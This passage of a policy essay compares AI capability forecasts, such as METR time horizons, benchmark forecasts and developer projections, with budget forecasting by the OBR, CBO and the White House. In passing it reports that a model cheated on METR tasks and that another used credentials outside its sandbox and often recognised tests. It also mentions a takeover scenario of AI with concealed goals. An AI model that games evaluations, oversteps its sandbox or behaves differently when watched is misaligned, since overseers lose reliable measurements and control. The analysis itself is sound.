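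Gaps that large are a serious problem for anyone who takes a time horizon to be the length of job a company can give an AI system. They are weaker evidence that the forecasts of METR's measure were wrong, because the companies' tasks are different from METR's and messier. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across kinds of work.

Other tests support Naam's broader complaint. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard expected of an employee. METR's November update included tasks that need judgement as well as checkable ones. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

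Revenue fits this pattern less well. Companies' spending on AI grew much faster than forecasters expected, which would be odd if AI were useful only in tests.

### Forecasts for 2026 so far

The year has a few weeks left, but some forecasts for it have already proved wrong. Most of the figures below come from Todd, who took part in a Forecasting Research Institute panel. The index in the last row combines dozens of benchmarks, and its latest value comes from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

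| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Forecaster | Forecast | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most of the panel | 3 hours | 3 hours by April |
| FrontierMath | Todd | 32% | 94% by September |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
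| Epoch Capabilities Index | Cotra | 169 | 166 for GPT-6 Astra |

Cotra's forecast for the index has been the most accurate. She expected it to rise 15 points, from 154 to 169, almost exactly a year's gain at its recent pace. Two newer models have since overtaken GPT-6 Astra, so the final figure may be even closer to her forecast.

The largest misses were in mathematics. In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid flow, which its AI agents had found in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). Todd had given AI a 7 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of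 2027. In January Cotra had predicted that AI would probably still be unable to write a paper publishable in a top mathematics journal by December.

Forecasters were more accurate about AI's effect on the wider economy. Todd and most others on the panel expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and he reports that there has been none.

### Too low, or only early to fail?

Todd concludes that almost everyone underestimated AI over the past 18 months. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, and AI experts did better. Those who were too optimistic were mostly leaders of AI companies. He suggests that what these leaders promised within six months took six to 18 months.

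But his method makes underestimates easier to find than overestimates. A forecast that AI will reach 97 per cent on a benchmark in 2030 can prove too slow in 2026, but it cannot prove too fast until 2030 is over. Scoring forecasts for December in October has the same effect. The researchers who said 2054 have already missed by 28 years, but nobody can yet test a forecast of superintelligence in 2028.

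Forecasts whose dates have passed give a fairer and more mixed picture. In the survey for 2025, the median forecast was too low on three of the four benchmarks scored in percentages, and the average error was −6.6 points. It was also too low on revenue, but too high on public concern. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had taken seriously the possibility that models might reach an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5, released that month, reached about two hours and 17 minutes.

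Opus 4.6 probably passed eight hours the following February, so that idea was only about six months early. When something grows exponentially, a large error in level can be a small error in timing. If the outturn is *r* times the forecast and the quantity doubles every *D* months, the forecast was late by

*D* × log₂(*r*) months

AI companies' revenue grew by a factor of 4.8 in 2025, doubling about every 5.3 months. Actual revenue was 1.9 times the forecast, so at that growth rate it reached the forecast level about five months early. A minister deciding when to act might tolerate a five-month error, but one deciding how much tax revenue to expect would not tolerate a forecast that was too low by almost half.

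One-year forecasts of AI capabilities have mostly missed by months, while the longer-range forecasts that can be scored so far were often years too slow. Errors probably grow with the horizon, as they do for budget forecasts, but there are too few long-range forecasts to say how quickly. The sample scored so far is also skewed towards forecasts that were too slow.

The tests are also less independent than they appear. Eli Lifland, who helped write *AI 2027*, decided how to score the 2025 survey and what the correct answers were. He kept his own name off its leaderboard, but two of his colleagues finished in the top 20. Cotra entered the same survey and now works for the organisation whose measurements will determine whether her forecast was right. None of this suggests bad faith, and all of these forecasters published their misses. But critics can check a budget office's forecasts against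 figures from a separate statistics agency, and they often have no such independent source for AI forecasts.

The outcomes also depend on one another. Epoch AI points out that scores on the 2025 benchmarks tend to rise together, perhaps because they reflect the same underlying ability. A single unexpectedly good training method would make all the forecasts too low, as one energy shock threw off a run of the Bank of England's inflation forecasts. The 2025 survey is therefore closer to one observation than to eleven. If each year adds one more, forecasters will have ten observations by the end of 2034.

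## Which way do incentives push projections of AI capability, benefit and risk?

With few scored forecasts to go on, a minister might judge an AI projection by who made it and what they stood to gain. That suspicion is reasonable, because governments have published budget forecasts that suited them. But while everyone agrees on what an optimistic budget forecast is, an optimist about AI may expect systems to improve quickly, to make the economy much larger or to do little harm, and these are separate beliefs.

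Many people who expect high AI capability, benefit or risk don't expect all three. The AI Futures Project expects fast progress and fears the result. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), the US president's Council of Economic Advisers expects large gains from AI but sets aside systems that could do everything a person can. Someone who thinks progress will stall expects little economic growth from AI and, usually, little danger. Calling any of them "biased towards optimism" doesn't specify whether their projection of capability, benefit or risk is supposed to be wrong.

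### Three official estimates of what AI adds to growth

Economic benefit is the easiest of the three to examine, because official bodies have published figures for it.

CBO (2026) named the wider use of generative AI as a source of faster productivity growth in its February 2026 outlook. *The Congressional Budget Office’s Updated Projections*, from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI, 2026), a think tank, puts the increase CBO assumed at 0.1 percentage points a year. Bove (2026), in *Trump’s immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out of the workforce*, reported for Fortune that this would make output about 1 per cent higher by 2036 than it would be without AI.

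In November 2025, the OBR allowed for AI to add 0.2 points by the end of its five-year forecast. It thought AI could add up to 0.8 points within ten years, according to Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain’s Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025).

In April 2026, the White House Council of Economic Advisers forecast in *The Year in Review and the Years Ahead* (2026) that productivity would grow by 2.9 per cent a year until 2036, compared with 2.1 per cent between 1953 and 2019. The council credits AI, deregulation and tax cuts that encourage investment, but doesn't say how much each contributes.

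| | AI's effect on productivity growth | Timing | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBO | 0.1 points a year | 2026 to 2036 | AI is a key uncertainty |
| OBR | 0.2 points in the central forecast, possibly up to 0.8 | 0.2 by 2030; most of the larger effect after that | Highly uncertain, with a separate path for faster growth |
| White House | No separate figure | Overall productivity growth averages 2.9% from mid-2025 | Past errors and sensitivity tests for growth as a whole |

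The OBR's 0.8 points is an amount that AI might come to add to annual productivity growth, so the total gain depends on how quickly the boost reaches that level. If the boost rose in equal steps from nothing to 0.8 points over ten years, output per hour would end up about 4½ per cent higher than without it. With the full 0.8 points from the first year, it would end up about 8 per cent higher.

CBO's allowance for AI is too small to offset the slowdown in its forecast. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects that the economy's potential growth will slow from 2.1 per cent a year before 2031 to 1.8 per cent afterwards, because productivity will grow more slowly. The OBR expects AI to help most in those later years.

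The White House forecast is the hardest to check. It puts productivity growth 0.8 percentage points above its long-run average. Econbrowser's *What Drives the Administration’s Trend GDP Forecast?* (2026) points to another chapter of the same report, where the council estimates that reversing Biden-era regulations could add between 0.29 and 0.78 points to annual GDP growth. That would leave between almost nothing and half a point for AI and the tax cuts together. The White House may therefore expect much more from AI than CBO does, or slightly less, and nobody will be able to test its assumption about AI, whatever happens to productivity.

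The timing is also odd. In January the council noted that much of the productivity growth of the 1990s came from technology firms had bought in the 1970s and 1980s. If AI follows that pattern, it cannot explain why productivity growth would speed up almost immediately.

### What faster growth is worth to a finance ministry

The White House expects the US economy to grow by 3.0 per cent a year, and CBO expects 1.8 per cent. The difference is twelve times CBO's allowance for AI. By 2036, the economy would be about 14 per cent larger under the White House forecast than under CBO's.

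Assuming faster growth also makes the budget projections look much better. *CBO's Estimate of the President's FY 2027 Budget*, an analysis by another think tank, the American Action Forum, puts federal debt in 2036 at 121 per cent of GDP on CBO's assumptions and 94 per cent on the White House's. It attributes a $7.8 trillion difference in revenue to growth, which is probably too much. By the White House's own rule of thumb, growth 1 point lower throughout the period would reduce revenue by $4.4 trillion, so a 1.2-point difference would account for about $5.2 trillion. The White House also expects taxes to take a larger share of GDP by 2036 than CBO does.

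The motive to forecast high growth is therefore strong, and past forecasts offer a way to check its effect. Since 2002, administrations have overestimated growth over the following two years by an average of 1.0 percentage point, according to the White House (2026). CBO and the Blue Chip private forecasters overestimated it by 0.4 points. Because all three were forecasting the same growth, the administrations' forecasts must have averaged about 0.6 points higher than CBO's. For 2026 and 2027, the difference is about 1.3 points, more than twice as large.

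The White House says its forecast differs from CBO's because it assumes the president's policies will take effect, while CBO assumes current law. That accounts for some of the difference, but AI's effect on growth doesn't depend on new legislation, and CBO's forecast includes it too. Private forecasters can also assume the policies will pass, yet Econbrowser found that the White House's path for GDP was above even the highest forecast in the Wall Street Journal's April survey.

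CBO estimates a two-thirds chance that GDP, before adjusting for inflation, will grow by an average of 2.7 to 5.1 per cent a year from the end of 2024 to the end of 2036. The White House's central forecast averages about 5.1 per cent, the top of that range. If the remaining probability is split evenly between faster and slower growth, CBO's estimate implies about a one-in-six chance of growth faster than the White House forecasts.

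This record is good evidence that White House growth forecasts run high, but much weaker evidence about the White House's view of AI. Most of it comes from years when nobody was forecasting gains from generative AI, and administrations of both parties found other reasons to expect fast growth before AI became one.

The British Treasury would also benefit from a higher productivity forecast. In November 2025 the OBR forecast a current budget surplus of £22 billion in 2029-30. It calculated that the surplus would be £59 billion if productivity growth reached 1.5 per cent instead of 1.0 per cent, partly through larger gains from AI. But the chancellor could not choose the higher figure. When a member of Parliament asked whether the Treasury's long-term modelling included AI, the minister replied that the OBR was the official forecaster (Reynolds 2025, *Fiscal Policy*). The OBR could have improved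 the chancellor's figures by making a larger allowance for AI, but it lowered its overall productivity forecast instead. This is one decision by one institution, and it does not show that the OBR's allowance of 0.2 points for AI is right.

A finance ministry can also err when it estimates how the growth it has forecast will affect the budget. *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash, 2026) estimates that an exceptional productivity boom could cut the US deficit by about 5 per cent of GDP by 2036, but that side effects of AI could cancel more than half of that. If AI helps people live longer, for instance, governments will pay more in pensions.

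Doug Elmendorf, a former CBO director, co-wrote a paper with a more hopeful result. Even if AI permanently displaced workers and shifted income to the owners of capital, federal debt would be about 126 per cent of GDP, 49 percentage points below the baseline, Columbia Gorge News reports. But that assumes the government does nothing to help displaced workers, which Elmendorf neither expects nor recommends. A treasury that counted the extra tax revenue but left out the cost of that help would publish an overly optimistic budget forecast, even if its growth forecast were exactly right.

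### Do the people who sell AI advice give the highest numbers?

In its January paper, the Council of Economic Advisers collected estimates of how much AI will raise GDP. Consultancies and banks have an interest in large estimates because they advise clients on AI and help finance it. If that interest determined the estimates, theirs should be the highest.

Banks' and consultancies' estimates of the economic gain from AI are mostly in the middle of the range. Goldman Sachs expects a gain of 7 per cent over ten years, and McKinsey expects 2.4 to 4.1 per cent in the long run. PricewaterhouseCoopers gives a range of 1 to 15 per cent, which covers most of the other estimates. Academic and central-bank economists are at both ends. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimates 0.9 to 1.6 per cent over ten years, while Aldasoro and colleagues, in a Bank for International Settlements working paper, estimate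 20 to 45 per cent. The highest figures depend on assuming that AI affects every sector of the economy at least a little.

This is a loose test, since some estimates are for the US and others for the world, and they cover different periods. Still, the estimates seem to depend more on the method used than on who employs the forecaster.

Commercial interests may have more influence on how companies present their estimates. BCG, a consultancy, estimates that AI will add between 0.3 and 0.8 percentage points a year to UK productivity growth, worth £400 billion to £1 trillion over a decade. The title of its study mentions only the £1 trillion figure. BCG calls its estimates conservative because they assume no improvement in AI's present capabilities. The OBR's highest figure is also 0.8 points, but BCG's implies a larger total gain because it applies across the decade, whereas the OBR thought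 AI might reach that rate towards the end.

The council made a more serious mistake when it argued that AI-related investment, which had raised GDP at an annualised rate of 1.3 per cent in the first half of 2025, seemed to rule out the lowest few estimates it had collected. Building data centres adds to GDP while the construction lasts, whether or not the computers make anyone more productive, and the council says in a footnote that the 1.3 per cent came before any productivity gains. Most of the estimates in the table are for the size of the economy about ten years later, when the building boom may be over.

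The mistake favours the conclusion the administration would prefer, but it is also easy to make. Nothing in the paper shows whether it was motivated or accidental.

### What developers promise and what they measure

AI developers need investors to expect fast progress, so they have a reason to promise it. They also want to avoid expensive regulation, which gives them a reason to play down both the danger of their systems and the speed of progress. A large developer might even gain by stressing the danger, if governments responded with rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow. Because these motives conflict, people can find one to explain almost any statement by a developer after the fact.

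In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That date is a target, like the Bank of England's 2 per cent for inflation, though investors and officials may treat it as a forecast. OpenAI could miss it because it underestimated the difficulty, spent the money on something else or decided to slow down. OpenAI also decides for itself what counts as an automated researcher.

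The company's measurements are more informative. In November OpenAI reported on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Without help, its agents had completed an estimated 46 per cent of those given to them in October, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent at writing the code that serves models to users.

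OpenAI's publication of the 25 per cent figure is poor evidence about its motives. A company that cared only about impressing investors would have left the figure out, but it might also reassure officials who worry about AI systems building their own successors. The figure does help an outsider judge how far the company is from its target.

Google DeepMind's statements seem to conflict. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI was writing most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reports that the company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate and that a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. In an interview at the end of November, senior DeepMind executive Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major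 factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

Incentives could explain the difference, with the company first reassuring people worried about safety and then exciting its customers, but both statements could also be true. If each improvement in AI is harder to find than the last, AI's help may be keeping progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. AI would then be a major cause of recent gains even though the index shows no speed-up. The company may also have learned something new in the weeks between the two statements. An official planning for faster progress should give more weight to the index, because the company can report it again next year and anyone can see whether the trend has changed.

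### Grading one's own model

A company that wants to sell a model has an obvious reason to rate the model's danger as low. In November 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Claude Mythos 5.2 as low, and it had some evidence for this. In tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed computing environment), the model used credentials or files from outside it in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for the earlier Mythos 5, as Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*.

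Compared with other recent Claude models, this one also more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested. AISI, the British testing institute, found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version considered this possibility in 96 per cent of cases in one alignment test. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so the 3.1 per cent could understate the problem. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. Because the tests may be misleading, the rating could be too low even if nobody lowered it on purpose.

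In 2025 OpenAI raised all three of the danger ratings that forecasters had been asked about, apparently against its own interest. But such ratings largely measure what a model can do. Officials can read a high cybersecurity rating as a warning about misuse, while customers can read it as evidence that the model is very good at hacking. OpenAI therefore has an incentive to raise the ratings to look capable and to lower them to look safe.

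### People who are paid to worry

Alarming projections help safety institutes and campaign groups get the attention and funding they need, so one would expect these organisations to overestimate how fast dangerous capabilities grow.

So far, AISI has underestimated how quickly AI's hacking ability is growing. Its first estimate of the growth rate was too low, and so was its higher second one. It also declined to project the trend to a specific date, although a dated warning would have attracted more attention. AISI has reasons for restraint as well, because it is part of a government that wants AI investment. Two estimates of one trend are too few to show that AISI is habitually cautious, but they don't support the charge that it exaggerates.

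*AI 2027* fits the charge of exaggeration better, since its forecasters chose a scenario faster than their median forecast, and progress has been slower than the scenario predicted. A dramatic scenario probably reached more readers than a slower one would have. But the forecasters published the unfavorable grades their predictions received.

Nobody can run even this rough check on estimates of catastrophic risk. If one group puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this decade at 1 per cent and another at 20 per cent, a decade without one would be unsurprising under either estimate. Campaigners may exaggerate such risks and companies may understate them, and it could be a long time before anyone could tell from the record.

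Budget campaigners have interests too. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, which wants lower deficits, calls the White House's growth assumptions overly optimistic in *An Overview of the President's FY 2027 Budget*. A bad budget outlook helps the group's cause. Readers can check this claim without trusting the group by comparing the White House forecast with those of dozens of private economists.

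### The pull towards a safe number

Independent forecasters have no product or budget to defend, but they have reputations to protect. They attract less blame for a mistake everyone else made than for one they made alone. For a new technology, that could push them toward low projections close to past experience.

CBO's allowance for AI may be an example. CBO (2026) aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes, but its projected gain of 1 per cent by 2036 is close to the bottom of the council's table, where estimates run from about 1 per cent to 45 per cent. Elmendorf, who knows how the agency works and no longer has to defend its forecasts to Congress, has said that he would include a bigger boost from AI than CBO did if he were writing a forecast now.

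The middle estimate in the council's table of studies is not necessarily the most likely outcome, though. CBO's economists may have read the same studies and found the lower estimates more convincing. The best evidence supporting their caution is that no large effect of AI on national output had appeared by the autumn of 2026.

Superforecasters, whose reputations depend on accuracy, have underestimated AI capabilities by more than most other groups. Their professional habit of expecting little change could explain this, as could limited knowledge of AI. Neither explanation requires a motive to underestimate, just as private economists' optimism about budgets could be explained without a motive.

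### Telling a motive from a bias

To show that an incentive moves a forecast, a researcher needs forecasts of the same quantity from people with different incentives, along with the actual result. For US growth, White House and CBO forecasts allow this comparison. For AI capability, the nearest equivalent is Todd's finding that those who expected too much were mostly company leaders, while experts without their responsibilities came closer. This is consistent with the need to raise money pushing forecasts up. But leaders' public promises are loosely worded and are not a representative sample. People who believe that AI will improve very fast are also more likely to found an AI company, so the belief may have come before the incentive.

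The forecasts that have been checked against outcomes do not all err in the same direction either, so a minister who lowered every projection from someone with a stake in AI would have made some of the better ones less accurate.

Frankel and Schreger noticed that many deficit forecasts fell just inside the 3 per cent limit, which gave them a sharper test for budget forecasts. A similar test might work for AI risk. Suppose companies must add expensive safeguards once a model scores above a certain level on a test of dangerous skill. If the companies' own scores bunched just below that level while outside testers' scores for the same models did not, the companies would probably be adjusting their assessments. Researchers would need scores for many models from both the companies and the outside testers. The scores would have to be numerical, because a grade such as "low" does not show how close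 a model came to the next grade.

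## Which lessons carry over to AI, and which do not?

Besides the test for bunched scores, AI policymakers could borrow several methods from economists who study budget forecasts. But these methods rely on conditions that economists can largely take for granted, such as a long record of published forecast errors and statistics that mean the same thing from year to year. AI forecasting meets only some of these conditions.

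### Can anyone draw bands from so few errors?

CBO can check its economic forecasts against actual results going back to 1976, which gives it about 25 non-overlapping two-year periods. Most of the scored AI forecasts are for 2025 and 2026.

An analyst could try to lengthen the record by testing a simple rule on old data, as the Bank of England's staff do. Greenblatt estimated in August 2025 that time horizons had doubled about every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days so far in 2025. METR's latest estimate of the doubling time is 3.6 months, or about 110 days. Assuming each January that last year's pace would continue would have given forecasts of 2.0 doublings in 2025 and 2.7 in 2026. The later estimates imply 2.7 and 3.3, so the forecasts were too low by 0.7 and 0.6 doublings. Two errors are too few to show whether the rule is biased, and far too few for a fan chart.

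Long records of past errors have not always helped economists judge how wrong their later forecasts would be. The Bank's errors from 2015–19 were a very poor guide to its errors in 2022–25. But economists can at least choose whether to base their uncertainty bands on errors from calm or turbulent periods. AI forecasters have no errors from a period when progress slowed sharply, so they cannot use past errors to estimate how wrong they would be in such a period.

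The forecasting record for one AI skill is not a safe guide to forecasts of another. Epoch AI looked for a recent acceleration in AI progress and found it on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have worked hard on both fields, partly because computers can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress in other skills may not have sped up as much.

### Revised figures and replaced tests

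Economists also have to choose which version of the data to score forecasts against, because official figures are revised. Bank of England staff found that the Bank's forecasts of GDP growth looked more accurate against the first official figures than against later ones. But statisticians are trying to measure the same thing in each version, and they can usually recalculate earlier years when they improve their methods.

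METR can do that only in part. When it changed its tasks in January 2026, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55 per cent and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent, although neither model had changed. Because older estimates fell and newer ones rose, the estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, raising the implied annual growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. The new rate was within the old margin of error, and METR considers the new tasks better, but it accepts that they measure a slightly different quantity. It could not retest some of the older models because their developers had withdrawn them.

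The scoring rules can matter even more than the choice of tasks. METR's June test of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that often cheated, produced three possible time horizons, according to the trade publication R&D World. The figure was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, which is METR's standard rule, and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Leaving out the attempts with cheating gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. The lowest and highest figures differ by more than 4½ doublings, or about 16 months of progress at the current rate.

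Tests with a maximum score distort the error record in another way. Once the best model scores 95 per cent, a forecast of at least 95 per cent can be too low by at most 5 points. Errors shrink as a test becomes too easy and grow again when researchers introduce a harder one, even if forecasters' skill hasn't changed.

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) makes the more basic objection that AI capability has no unit like the degree Celsius, which is the same amount of extra heat anywhere on the scale. A given rise in a benchmark score, or one doubling of the time horizon, may be a large improvement at one point and a small one at another. Fithian's finding that two-minute and half-hour tasks were almost equally hard for AI supports this objection. An average error over several years therefore combines errors that may not be comparable.

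This is a serious problem for the error measures that budget offices use, but a government can avoid much of it by asking a narrower yes-or-no question, such as "Will any model complete at least half of these 50 tasks by December 2028, under these rules?" Forecasters can give a probability and score themselves later without knowing how much better one model is than another. The test has to stay secret and unchanged until 2028, and the tasks have to matter to the decision.

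### From 27 hours to 89 or 272

Kinniment and colleagues reported time horizons of up to 27 hours in November 2026, doubling about every 3.6 months. Kwa and colleagues (2025), who introduced the measure for METR, had estimated a doubling time of about seven months. If growth is steady, the time horizon after *t* months is

*H*(*t*) = 27 × 2^(*t*/*D*)

where *D* is the doubling time in months. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a year contains 12 / 3.6 = 3.3 doublings, which multiply the horizon by about 10. With a doubling time of seven months, it contains 1.7 doublings, which multiply it by about 3.3. The middle column below uses the number of doublings halfway between the two.

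| | Doubling every 7 months | Halfway, in doublings | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doublings after one year | 1.7 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Time horizon after one year | 89 hours | 155 hours | 272 hours |
| Doublings after two years | 3.4 | 5.0 | 6.7 |
| Time horizon after two years | 291 hours | 893 hours | 2,743 hours |

After one year the range extends 0.8 doublings either side of the middle, but 66 hours below it and 117 hours above it. After two years it extends 602 hours below and 1,850 above. Each doubling adds twice as many hours as the one before, so one extra doubling adds more hours than one fewer takes away. Cotra's January forecast was uneven in the same way. Her lower and upper figures, 15 and 40 hours, differed from her median of 24 by similar ratios, but the lower was 9 hours below it and the upper 16 hours above.

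The lopsidedness also separates the median from the mean. Suppose, for illustration, that the number of doublings follows a normal distribution and the outer columns mark an 80 per cent band. Then

mean = median × exp[(σ ln 2)² / 2]

where σ is the standard deviation in doublings, about 0.63 after one year and 1.26 after two. The mean is 171 hours after one year and about 1,310 after two, compared with medians of 155 and 893. A public body that gave "the expected time horizon" in two years without naming the measure could mean either figure.

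Differences between budget forecasts also compound, but much more slowly. The gap between the White House's and CBO's growth forecasts would make the economy 14 per cent larger after about a decade, while the gap between the two doubling times makes the time horizon three times as long after one year. Forecasters should therefore draw any uncertainty band for the time horizon in doublings and then convert its limits into hours.

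The starting point is also uncertain. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic mistake in timing the human workers could move METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings. If the same is true of the new tasks, this error matters more over the next year than the disagreement about growth. It might not affect the forecaster's score, because the outturn would contain the same mistake, but it would mislead a minister who wanted to know what the systems could do.

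A minister who cares about timing faces a smaller range. AI would reach a time horizon of 160 hours, about a month's work, in 9 months at the faster rate, 12 at the middle one and 18 at the slower one. This range is lopsided too, but towards later dates. Reviewing forecasts once a year, as the OBR does for productivity, would be too slow, since time horizons could grow tenfold between reviews. Nordhaus's test of revisions would still work, provided forecasters kept predicting the time horizon for the same date and measured their revisions in doublings.

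Planned Obsolescence questions whether the difference between 89 and 272 hours has much practical importance. Cotra points out that people can rarely divide a one-hour programming task among several workers, but can usually split up a month-long project. If AI agents could reliably complete 80-hour tasks, some might manage projects and assign the pieces to others, and the length of the whole project would matter less. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a large project well is itself a long and difficult task.

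Energy forecasters have already struggled to predict the growth of a fast-growing technology. During the 2010s, the main scenario in the International Energy Agency's annual outlook repeatedly underestimated the growth of solar power. It often showed yearly installations levelling off, but they kept rising. The agency replied, correctly, that its scenarios followed from governments' announced policies and were not forecasts, but anyone who used them as forecasts expected too little solar growth year after year.

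### When people act on the projection

A budget forecast can look too pessimistic because ministers acted on it, and warnings about AI have the same problem. The Government Office for Science says that AI could cause serious and possibly existential harm if governments do not intervene. If they intervene and the harm never happens, nobody will be able to tell from the outcome alone whether the warning was right.

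Epidemiologists faced this problem in March 2020, when a team at Imperial College London estimated that about 510,000 people in Great Britain would die if nobody did anything to control the coronavirus. The government ordered a lockdown a week later, and far fewer people died that year. The lower death toll did not refute the estimate, which assumed that people would carry on as normal.

Climate scientists deal with feedback by projecting warming for several possible paths of greenhouse gas emissions. Once they know actual emissions, they can check how well their models predicted the warming that followed. This separates mistakes about the climate from mistakes about what governments would do. The OBR similarly separates the cost of later policies from its other errors, and the Bank of England reruns old forecasts with actual energy prices.

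AI forecasters could copy official forecasters by stating how much computing power and what regulation they assume. This would make their projections clearer, but scoring them would be harder than scoring official forecasts, because AI forecasters have no comparably tested model of how much an extra safety rule or another $10 billion of chips changes what AI can do. Critics would still argue about how much of any error came from policy.

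Developers react to measurements too. In its analysis of the 2025 survey, Epoch AI notes that many companies optimise their models for SWE-bench Verified, and that some people's job is to raise the score. If a government published a projection for one benchmark, companies might concentrate on that benchmark. The projection could then come true without AI getting much better at anything else.

A developer can also make a projection impossible to score, as OpenAI did when it dropped persuasion from its danger ratings. British ministers can change which measure of borrowing they target, but the statistics agency can keep publishing the old one, so forecasts of it can still be scored.

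### Which mistakes can a government undo?

The UK borrowed £65 billion more than the OBR forecast in 2024-25. At an illustrative interest rate of 4 per cent, the extra borrowing would cost £2.6 billion a year until a later government repaid it. This is expensive, but a chancellor can correct it by raising taxes or cutting spending.

Some mistakes about AI would be much harder to correct. If a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and people then use the model to make weapons, nobody can recall every copy. In the Government Office for Science's Take-Off scenario, AI systems with concealed goals gain significant control over critical systems. Ministers who had expected slower progress might not get another chance to add safeguards.

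When being late costs more than being early, officials should prepare before the central forecast date. Suppose each month of preparing too early costs *a* and each month of preparing too late costs *b*. The average cost is lowest when officials choose the date for which

P(the capability has arrived by then) = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

If being late is nine times as bad as being early, the right-hand side is 10 per cent. Under the illustrative 80 per cent band above, officials should then have safeguards against AI that can do month-long tasks ready in 9 months, even though the central date is 12 months away.

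The formula is less useful for catastrophes. If *b* is treated as practically unlimited, officials should prepare immediately regardless of the forecast, so the argument is about how large *b* is. Strict safeguards can also do permanent harm. If they delayed a medical breakthrough, some patients would die before it arrived.

Budget errors can also do lasting harm. A government that loses its lenders' trust may have to make sudden cuts that damage people's health or education for life. And many errors about AI are ordinary fiscal errors, as when a treasury overestimates AI's contribution to growth and borrows more than it planned, which it can correct later. Error measures that treat overestimates and underestimates alike are reasonable for such projections of benefit, but not for projections of severe and irreversible harm.

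### What developers know first

The OBR has a legal right to information, whereas METR depends much more on developers' cooperation. For METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave it access to the model's raw written reasoning and answered questions about the model. METR (2026) disclosed that, in return, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve what METR published.

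According to Newsroom America, METR published a heavily redacted study of Anthropic in November, which suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress there. Naam says that Anthropic made METR remove the most compelling evidence. As a result, outsiders could not properly check a conclusion that could matter a great deal for their forecasts.

Even without redactions, a public forecaster sees new models late. METR publishes time horizons only for public models, and it warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable ones. Testing usually takes at least one or two weeks, and some notable models never get an estimate. Developers, by contrast, can test a model before they release it and know how much computing power they plan to use for the next one.

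Access to information does not guarantee good forecasts. Treasury officials before 2010 knew more about British tax revenue than any outsider and were still too optimistic. Some leaders of AI companies have likewise been too optimistic about their own products. A public forecaster needs the developers' evidence and the freedom to draw unwelcome conclusions from it.

Parliament solved the OBR's access problem with a law. Governments could do the same for AI, but it would be harder because the OBR's information comes mostly from its own government, while a few private companies hold much of the evidence about AI. Many of these companies are American, so a British or European forecaster would probably also need an agreement with the US government or with the companies.

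### Five practices from budget forecasting

| Practice | Does it carry over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing error records | Yes | Forecasters can start at once if they keep every dated edition and fix the test and scoring rules in advance. The record will say little about bias for years. |
| Fan charts drawn from past errors | No, for now | There are too few errors, none from a sharp slowdown, and the tests keep changing. Forecasters could draw a band in doublings, but would have to label it as judgement. |
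| Scenarios | Yes | They need no error record and can include outcomes that nobody has seen before. They have the same weakness as economic scenarios, because costly decisions also require probabilities. |
| Rules for revising forecasts | With changes | Fixed review dates and published reasons still help, but a yearly review is too slow for a measure that can grow tenfold in a year. |
| Independence | With changes | It removes a motive to shade the figures, but an AI forecaster also needs access to evidence that private companies hold. |

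## How should AI rules and institutions allow for forecast error?

Governments have to write AI rules while AI forecasts are still unreliable, so the rules need to work tolerably well when the forecasts are wrong. Britain's fiscal mandate is a warning, because chancellors have left themselves so little room for error that ordinary changes in the forecast have driven tax policy.

### What £15 billion of headroom buys

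In October 2026 the OBR put the government's chance of meeting its mandate at 56 per cent. The government had £15 billion of headroom, but a half-point change in productivity growth could move borrowing in 2030-31 by £40 billion to £50 billion. That is the year after the target year, but even half of a £40 billion rise would exceed the headroom.

Better odds would be expensive.

| Chance of meeting the mandate | Headroom needed in 2029-30 |
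|---|---|
| 56% | £15 billion |
| 60% | £25 billion |
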